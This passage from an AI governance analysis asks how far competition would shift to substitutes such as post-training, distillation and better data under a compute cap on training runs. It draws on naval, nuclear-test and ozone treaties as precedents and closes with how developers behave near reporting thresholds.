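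Earlier studies reviewed by Beverelli and colleagues also conflict. Goldberg and Pavcnik found that tariffs and non-tariff measures fell together during Colombia's reforms of 1985 to 1994. Moore and Zanardi found that tariff cuts in 35 countries did not generally lead to more antidumping cases. The exception was a small group of developing countries that already used antidumping heavily, where a large tariff cut made a case about 25 per cent more likely.

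WTO members have closed part of the gap. Under agreements in force since 1995, they may not use technical or food safety rules to discriminate against foreigners, and food safety rules need scientific evidence. Members also banned new voluntary export restraints and converted most quotas on farm products into tariffs, which put the displaced protection back into a form they could negotiate over. Tariff agreements clearly achieved their aim if the Turkish estimate of leakage is right, but if the estimate by Niu and colleagues is right, much of the fall in tariffs made little difference to total protection. Leakage estimates range from a fifth to nearly all even for trade protection, which is well documented, so any precise forecast of leakage from a compute cap deserves little confidence.

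### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers, together called capital ships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches and, with a few exceptions, no party could start building one for ten years. The treaty also limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers.

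The treaty limited other surface warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but it did not limit their number. The negotiators had tried to set totals for smaller ships as well. They failed largely because France would not accept a low limit on submarines, and without that limit Britain would not restrict the ships that hunted them.

In 1922, none of the three largest navies had a modern cruiser with 8-inch guns. Japan started building two with guns of about that size before the end of the year. Britain and the United States followed with ships at or close to the 10,000-ton maximum, so the upper limit became a standard design. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to set a total for cruisers. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its sea routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In 1929 the US Congress authorised fifteen more large cruisers.

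The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap, eight years after the Washington treaty. It divided cruisers into heavy (guns above 6.1 inches) and light, and limited both. France and Italy did not accept these limits.

| Limit in the London Treaty | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
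| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

In 1930, the London treaty also closed a smaller loophole by counting aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less towards a navy's total. The Washington treaty had left them out, and Japan had designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to take advantage of this.

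Designers then found ways around the new terms. Japan's *Mogami* class officially counted as light cruisers because they carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, but Japan designed them to take 8-inch guns later and fitted those once the treaties had lapsed. The United States answered with large light cruisers of its own. Ships below 600 tons were exempt, so Japan put the weapons of a much bigger ship on torpedo boats under that weight. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934 because it was top-heavy. This substitute cost more and worked less well than the thing it replaced.

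Despite this displacement, the Washington treaty stopped the race in capital ships, which was its main purpose. After Britain began the two battleships that the treaty allowed it, no party laid down another capital ship until France did at the end of 1932. The competition in cruisers was smaller. The 45 heavy cruisers in the table total about 435,000 tons, while the treaty let the same three navies keep 1,365,000 tons of capital ships.

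The treaties collapsed because Japan left, not mainly because of the cruiser loophole. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Many Japanese officers had never accepted a fixed ratio that put their navy below the American and British ones, and after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 its government became less and less interested in cooperating with either country.

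Closing the loophole may even have made the collapse more likely. The London treaty applied an unfavourable ratio to cruisers, where Japan had previously been free to catch up, and opponents accused the government of overriding the navy. In November 1930 an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed the treaty through. Hamaguchi died of his wounds the following year. A loophole can help make an unequal limit tolerable to the weaker party. If China accepted a compute cap that preserved an American lead, it might do so partly because it remained free to catch up through better algorithms.

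### Nuclear tests above and below ground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had negotiated for years over a ban on all tests, but the treaty allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders.

The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because a ban on them would have been hard to verify. A state can detect an atmospheric test from outside the testing country by collecting radioactive debris. An underground test produces seismic waves, which the instruments of the time could not always distinguish from those of an earthquake. Inspectors would have had to visit the site to be certain, and the Soviet Union feared they would use the visits for espionage.

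By early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over how many inspections a year a test ban should allow. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three and Washington asked for seven. Neither figure came from a scientific calculation. There were far more ambiguous tremors each year than inspectors could have visited under either proposal, so each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and about treaty language, so agreeing on five might not have produced a comprehensive ban.

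Opponents of such a ban could also point to *cavity decoupling*, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground hole. The technique is real, but a state using it to cheat would have to dig the hole in suitable rock, contain the radioactivity and hide the construction. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says that opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state, while supporters emphasised how hard decoupling would be. Scientific evidence ruled out some claims on each side but could not settle how much risk was acceptable. Daley expects the same dispute over the size of undeclared training run that an AI agreement must be able to detect.

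Testing moved underground. According to figures from the Arms Control Association and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the United States had carried out about 330 tests by the time it signed, roughly a third of them underground, and carried out about 700 more by 1992, all underground. The change was greater in the Soviet Union, which had set off about 220 nuclear explosions before the treaty, only two of them underground, and set off nearly 500 afterwards, all underground.

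The average number of tests per year also rose after the treaty, from about 18 to 24 in the United States and from about 16 to 18 in the Soviet Union. The pre-treaty averages are a poor baseline, because they include the early years of each programme and a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961. Compared with 1962, the numbers fell. The United States carried out 96 tests in 1962 and 45 in 1964, and the Soviet Union carried out 79 and 9. But 1962 is also a poor baseline, because much of that year's total was a rush after the pause. The treaty did not come close to stopping the development of weapons on either comparison.

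The treaty did stop most of the fallout. The three original parties ended their atmospheric tests, and radioactive carbon in the air, which had nearly doubled, began a long decline. France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. So the treaty succeeded as a public health measure and mostly failed as arms control. Underground testing hardly counts as leakage from the health measure, since it kept most of the radioactivity in the ground. But it was an excellent substitute for atmospheric testing in weapons development, and designers used it to develop new generations of warheads.

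It took 33 years to negotiate a treaty that also banned underground tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but that agreement came into force only in 1990. The Soviet Union carried out its last test that year and the United States in 1992, as the Cold War was ending. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. A group of scientific experts had spent two decades developing and testing ideas for its verification system, which Daley takes as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement. The treaty has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

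The partial ban may have contributed to the delay. Public fear of fallout, especially of radioactive strontium in children's milk, had pushed governments to negotiate. Once the tests were underground, people had much less reason to protest against them. An AI agreement that dealt with only the most visible part of the competition, such as large data centres, could similarly weaken the pressure to deal with the rest.

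### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. When they reach the stratosphere, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze both for three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten more years to comply.

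The original Montreal Protocol did not limit the obvious substitutes for CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) also destroy ozone, but far less of it. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and barely affect the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Car makers replaced CFC-12 in air conditioners with HFC-134a, which over a century traps more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The concentration of HFC-134a in the air rose from almost nothing in 1990 to more than 100 parts per trillion by 2020. The world's HFC emissions in 2020 had the warming effect of about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme.

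HFC-134a was better than CFC-12 even for the climate, because CFC-12 is roughly seven times as strong a greenhouse gas. But demand for cooling kept growing, so a less harmful gas could still do a lot of damage in total.

The parties closed these gaps one at a time. In 1990 they strengthened the CFC cuts to a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they added HCFCs. They did not add HFCs until the Kigali Amendment of 2016, 29 years after the original protocol. Under Kigali, most industrial countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045. The 2022 assessment estimates that these cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100.

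There were also hidden breaches of the protocol. By 2010 every party was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for ordinary uses, and official reports put production close to zero. Factories and old foam would keep leaking the gas for decades, but emissions should have kept falling. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes a year, after 2012. They inferred this because the concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. The most likely explanation was new, unreported production.

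A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. An environmental group had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. China's government inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level. The breach had taken roughly six years to discover, but emissions fell within about another year. The delay did limited damage because the ozone layer responds slowly, but a state that discovered six years late that a rival had been training forbidden AI models would be much worse off.

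The Montreal Protocol still has one loophole from its original text. It does not count CFCs that a factory uses up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. In 2023 Luke Western and colleagues reported that emissions of five minor CFCs, though still small, had risen between 2010 and 2020, and they suspected that this exemption was part of the reason.

The drafters also had to consider states that did not join, because CFC factories could have moved there, much like the carbon leakage that worries climate negotiators. Since 1990 the protocol has therefore banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and since 1993 it has banned exports to them. It also bans imports from non-parties of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The parties considered extending this ban to products made with CFCs that do not contain them, such as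 electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided that customs officers could not reliably identify these products. A non-party could be exempted from the bans if it showed that it was meeting the limits.

These rules put more pressure on states to join as membership grew, because a state outside the protocol lost access to the chemicals and to a growing share of its export markets. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. But from 1990 the parties also ran a fund that paid developing countries for the cost of switching, so nobody can say exactly how much of the participation came from the trade rules and how much from the money.

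This is the clearest success of the four cases. The parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 assessment projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Why some gaps closed and others stayed open

States could observe some substitutes more easily than others, which explains some of the difference. Foreign governments could count cruisers in shipyards and measure HFCs in the air, but they could not reliably identify small underground explosions from abroad, and that gap stayed open longest. Being able to observe a substitute was not enough to get it limited, though. The parties knew about HFCs in the 1990s but limited them only in 2016, when manufacturers had replacements ready to sell.

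The Montreal Protocol was also easier to repair. Its parties meet every year and can deepen the cuts in a chemical it already covers by a two-thirds majority, which binds all parties without new ratifications. New chemicals still require an amendment that each state has to ratify. By contrast, each of the three original parties to the test ban can veto any amendment, and the naval powers had to call a new conference to change their limits. At such a conference, a dissatisfied state could reopen negotiations on the whole agreement, as Japan did.

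What the parties were competing over probably matters more than either of these. No government gained from damage to another country's ozone layer, and once substitutes were available, chemical companies could switch at little cost. The value of battleships and warheads depends largely on what rivals have. A state that gives up a substitute for them also gives up a chance to improve its position, so it will demand more in return and fear cheating more. In the terms of the compute example above, *s*, the share of one side's gain that comes at the other's expense, is low for ozone-depleting chemicals and high for weapons.

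AI has features of both. States would share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophic accident, as they share the ozone layer, but they also expect AI to determine which of them is stronger. If that rivalry matters more to them, the naval treaties are the better guide. The parties to those treaties could see the main loophole and closed it within eight years, but they could not keep Japan in an agreement it no longer wanted.

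## Where does competition go when training compute is capped?

If states agreed to cap the compute of any single training run and every developer complied, developers would still have their money, researchers and chips, and they would look for other ways to build better models. No such cap exists, so nobody has observed this. But developers have already shifted effort between methods for commercial reasons, and researchers have estimated how much compute some of these methods save.

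### Post-training

Developers build a language model in two stages. During *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which produces a *base model*. During *post-training*, developers teach the base model to follow instructions and solve problems. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

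That changed around September 2024 with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Developers train them largely by having them attempt many problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its rough example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

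OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT was roughly 100 times larger than the last, and by that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though outsiders don't know the exact figures. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and post-training offered better returns. Applying the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, data and time.

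OpenAI's total use of compute probably still rose. Epoch AI, working from press reports of OpenAI's projections, estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A cap set at GPT-4.5's training compute would therefore not have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-5 or buying more chips. However, OpenAI made the switch because it offered better returns. A developer forced to switch by a treaty may find the returns lower.

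The returns also shrink as post-training grows. Tripling a stage that uses one per cent of the compute adds only two per cent to the total, but tripling a stage that uses half of it doubles the total. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months, but did not expect growth at such rates to last much more than a year. If a cap counted every operation in both stages, a developer would soon have to take compute from pre-training to do more post-training.

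*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a dispute over whether thresholds should cover only pre-training or also post-training and the compute a model uses once in service. If a cap covered only pre-training, developers could expand post-training without limit.

### Further training of released models

A developer can also keep training an existing model. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone accounted for 18 months of gains. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to confirm this. If the claim is right, a developer can improve its best model for a year and a half without a new pre-training run.

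How much a developer can gain under a cap by further training an existing model depends on how the cap counts training. If a treaty capped each run at 10²⁴ FLOP and counted runs separately, a developer could train the same model ten times in succession and put 10²⁵ FLOP into it. A rule that counts all the training a model has ever received would make this a breach. To enforce that rule, authorities would have to know each model's training history, which can be difficult for a model that anyone can download and modify.

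### More compute when the model is in use

Developers under a training cap can still let a finished model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and pick the best answer.

Longer reasoning improves a model's performance, but the gains tend to be similar each time the amount of reasoning is multiplied by a given factor, so steady improvement needs exponentially more computation. The developer also pays for longer reasoning on every question, whereas it pays for a training run only once. This makes use-time compute a poor substitute for a better-trained model in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

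The cost of running a model matters much less to a state that wants answers to a few very valuable questions. An intelligence service looking for a flaw in a rival's software could run a model on the problem for weeks. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* granted that this cost would hardly matter if today's AI tasks were catastrophically dangerous, but argued that it does matter for most tasks of economic value. A training cap would therefore restrain mass-market AI more than the uses that most worry security officials.

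### Distillation

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher.

But that figure leaves out the teacher's training, without which the student could not have learned with so little compute. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but does not open up new ones. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer cannot use distillation to go beyond the capabilities that run achieved.

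If a treaty capped training compute below the level used for existing models, developers could distill those models' abilities into smaller ones that comply with the cap. The MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave dozens of larger models to distill from, and developers could spend the first years of the agreement doing so. After that, they would have no stronger models left to copy unless a non-party trained a larger one.

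Developers could partly get round this by combining distillation with use-time compute. Suppose a developer runs a model that complies with the cap for hours on each of a million mathematics problems, keeps the answers that a checker confirms, and trains a second model to reach them in minutes. The second model could then be better than the first, even though no larger model was used to train it. This would probably work best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily. A treaty would need a rule on whether the compute used for the hours of reasoning counts towards the second model's training. Epoch AI raises the same question about data that a larger model generates for a smaller one, and leaves it open.

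### Better data

Developers can also train on better text. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested how much better text has contributed to pretraining progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public training dataset. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and compared the models' scores on fairly easy tests.

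Switching from the 2019 training text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 training recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7. Most of the improvement in text came from filtering. The 2019 collection held web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the 2025 collection came from a copy of much of the web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick pages that help a model learn.

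Text filtering is hard for a treaty to police because it takes little compute and looks like ordinary office work. Its benefits may be limited, though. Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from careful selection because they have the capacity to learn from almost anything, and they point out that there is a limit to how far developers can filter a fixed stock of web pages. They did not test AI-generated text, which could add to that stock.

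### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually measure all of this progress together as the yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency, although better data accounts for part of it, and possibly most.

The best-known estimate is a factor of 3 a year, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others that covered only pre-training, in language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with newer data gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, concedes a serious criticism from the economist Parker Whitfill that the paper assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. This assumption is clearly false and could make the estimate much too high or too low.

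Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different method. Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years, because early models fail everything and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute and the quality of its methods:

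capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much additional compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

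e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. The first two Llama families suggest a factor of 4 or 5, and the third suggests 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

The same equation gives a rough idea of how fast models would improve under a cap. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute had been held constant, better methods alone would have produced 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. If that rate continued, an improvement the size of that gap would take nearly two years instead of one.

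Most of this continued progress would have happened without a cap, so it is not leakage in the sense defined earlier. It counts as displacement only to the extent that the cap makes developers work harder on methods than they otherwise would.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. For a series of capability levels on a published index, it measures how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60.

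The average is fragile because the estimates behind it vary widely. In the forum version's results table, compute falls by a factor of 2 a year at one capability level and by a factor of 30,000 at another. Critics on the forum suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. When the author left both out, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The critics also noted that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and that newer models often use more compute per answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is offset when the models are used. MIRI's overall forecast was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

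*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, each about 3x to 4x a year, measure different things and so agree less than they seem to. According to the paper, one of them measures the falling cost of running models, which mostly reflects distillation.

### How long a capped run takes to catch up

These rates determine how long a developer under a cap would need to match a training run ten times larger. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time in years is

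t = ln(10) / ln(r)

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to match a run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.57× | 5.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3× | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1.3 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 0.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 0.6 |

The first row uses the combined yearly gain from recipes and text that Patel and Han measured. They expect this figure to be an underestimate for large models, because their experiments were too small to capture many of the gains. For a run a hundred times larger, all the times in the table double.

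The calculation assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate under the cap. It also compares the capped developer with a fixed target, which is what the larger run could have achieved with the methods available at the start. A developer outside the agreement would benefit from new methods too, so it could keep its lead as long as it had more compute.

The high rates in the MIRI rows describe catching up with capabilities that someone has already reached, which is easier than being first. Followers can distil the leader's model, copy published methods, and invest knowing that the capability is achievable. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly cautions that, across the whole field, better algorithms may cut the cost of known capabilities faster than they extend the frontier.

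The right row depends on whether developers under the cap are catching up with larger models. They would be if a treaty capped training below the level of existing models, or if a non-party kept training larger ones, and a tenfold gap might then last less than a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a similar pattern without a cap: open models that run on a personal computer tend to reach the abilities of the frontier within a year. If everyone obeyed a cap near today's frontier, developers would have no larger models to catch up with, and a rate of 3 or 6 would be a better guide, if methods kept improving at all.

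Even at those rates, a fixed cap would quickly lose its effect. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the parties would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 5 × 10²¹ within three years to hold capability constant, which is below the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring training. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals generally involve regular revisions, but revisions this large would soon restrict training runs that a small company can afford.

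### Does research slow down when compute is scarce?

The assumption of a constant rate fails if a cap pushes more researchers into work on algorithms, or if it deprives them of the compute they need for experiments. In the compute example above, *g* is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

A cap on single runs leaves a lot of compute for research. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to media reports that Epoch AI summarises. If each experiment stayed under the cap, OpenAI could have continued nearly all of them and moved the chips reserved for giant runs to research.

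In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research staff can replace research compute. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one firm in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. The two are probably substitutes if firms respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, and probably complements if the ratio hardly changes.

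The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. At zero, the firm needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, and above 1 it can readily substitute one for the other. Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an elasticity of 2.58 between compute and researchers, which makes them good substitutes. Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current AI models, so a given amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as those models grow. It gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that neither input can replace the other.

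The same data thus support opposite answers, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the firms used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second model in particular, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the reports that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments.

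Even if the second model is right, a cap on single runs might not slow research. Suppose the largest models take 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a laboratory has 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for research, which is too little for even one full-size experiment. If a treaty then caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, the laboratory can run thirty experiments at the largest size allowed. Under the second model, its researchers would become more productive, at least at finding methods that work under the cap. A limit on the total number of chips would make them less productive, because they could run fewer experiments.

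### Do better algorithms need bigger runs?

A cap could slow progress in another way if the best new methods pay off only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by training small models, removing one modern improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Together, the tested improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

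At that scale, the savings were far below the factor of 22,000 that the 2024 paper by Ho and others implies for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with size. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only about one twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a total saving of a factor of 3,360. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88 per cent of that saving, measured on a logarithmic scale.

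This would mean that much of what looks like a stream of new ideas was a few old ideas used in ever larger runs. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. A modern type of Transformer seems to gain 63 per cent in efficiency over LSTMs every year as developers train larger versions, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Under a cap, the gains from larger runs would stop, so the rates in the table above could greatly overstate how fast a capped developer would catch up. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

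Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reaches a similar view from a literature review and tests on a small model. Three improvements that work at any scale together made training about 3.5 times more efficient. Methods that show their value only with a lot of compute, above all the Transformer, have brought gains of 10 to 50 times or more. One of the three, FlashAttention, would not help under a cap measured in FLOP, because it speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, as Gundlach and colleagues note.

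Developers may also fail to discover such methods if they can't try them in large runs. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, as saying that many changes look good in small models and then disappoint in large ones. A laboratory might also discard a valuable method because it does nothing in a small model. Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Josephson cites, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though very few laboratories can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers can get.

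There are good reasons not to rely too much on this evidence. The largest models in the main experiments of Gundlach and colleagues had about 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Epoch AI points out that the conclusions require extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also leave out post-training and better data, which were probably the most important sources of progress in recent years. Capabilities improved during 2025 although training compute grew little, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than larger runs do.

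The height of the cap also matters. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 75 times larger than the 2023 run size that Gundlach and colleagues used for their estimate, so developers capped at that level would keep all the gains they describe, even if the best methods need scale. They could also discover and use a new architecture that pays off at 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to advanced chips, shows how much developers can still do under such a limit. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for Llama 3.1-405B. Josephson credits several algorithmic improvements, but notes that the most important ones work best in large models. DeepSeek could use them because it still had many chips, though fewer than its rivals.

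AI systems that do research could change the balance again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks, which are human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI systems and compute for training. A cap on single training runs would restrict only compute for training. A developer could use its spare chips to run thousands of AI researchers, but Whitfill and Wu's data end too early to show how much that would help. If their second model is right, these AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

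### Close and weak substitutes

Distillation is the closest substitute for training compute when developers want to match an existing model, followed closely by post-training and better data. Together, these methods could plausibly close a tenfold compute gap within about two years, and perhaps within months. A cap below the training compute of existing models would therefore do little to stop those models' abilities from spreading.

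Distillation alone is useless for going beyond existing models. Post-training and repeated further training are close substitutes only if the treaty fails to count them. If it does count them, developers can still make a one-time gain by dividing their allowance better between the two stages. Better data is probably the strongest remaining substitute, since it takes little compute and there is no clear sign that it needs large runs, though most of the measurements come from very small models. New algorithms are a weaker substitute, especially under a low cap. More compute at inference is a poor substitute for training in mass-market services but a good one for a small number of important problems.

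On this evidence, *g* is probably positive for a cap that limits only the size of each training run, because it frees chips and researchers for other work. *g* would be lower, and could be negative, for an agreement that also limited how many chips each state may have. Such an agreement would then slow the unregulated channels as well as the regulated one, but it would also require states to give up much more.

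## What do developers and chip makers do near a threshold?

Under California's SB 53, a developer that trains a model with 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, while one that uses 0.99 × 10²⁶ has no duties, even though the two models would be practically identical. Because the duties start all at once, a developer slightly above the threshold can avoid them by using slightly less compute.

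French labour law has a well-studied threshold. Many obligations begin when a firm has 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that unusually many firms stay just below that number. Philippe Askenazy and co-authors later found that much of this clustering came from firms that under-reported their staff. AI developers could likewise keep their compute below a threshold or under-report it.

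### Why it pays to shrink a run

Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute costs $200 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model's value grows with the logarithm of its training compute. A developer has calculated that its most profitable run is 20 per cent above the threshold. At that size, the last unit of compute adds as much value as it costs, so the model's value in millions of dollars is 240 × ln(compute).

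If the developer cuts the run to the reporting threshold, it saves $40 million on compute but loses $240 million × ln(1.2), or $43.8 million, of value, for a net loss of $3.8 million. It therefore shrinks the run if reporting would cost more than that in staff, legal advice and delay.

The same calculation for developers with other plans gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Planned run, as a multiple of the threshold | Compute saved by shrinking to the line | Value lost | Net loss |
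|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 20 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 40 | 43.8 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 121.6 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 200 | 277.3 | 77.3 |

If reporting costs $10 million, every developer whose best training run is up to about a third above the threshold will shrink it to avoid reporting, and those planning larger runs will report. Models would then cluster just below the threshold, leaving a gap just above it.

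A developer could also wait for better methods. If these cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, they would make up for a 20 per cent smaller run in about two months.

A developer could stay under a threshold without shrinking its training run. It could split the work, for instance by leaving the last stage of training to another company, or relabel some of its computing as research or data preparation. Relabelling is worse for the authority than shrinking the run, because the developer ends up with the same model it would have built without the threshold.

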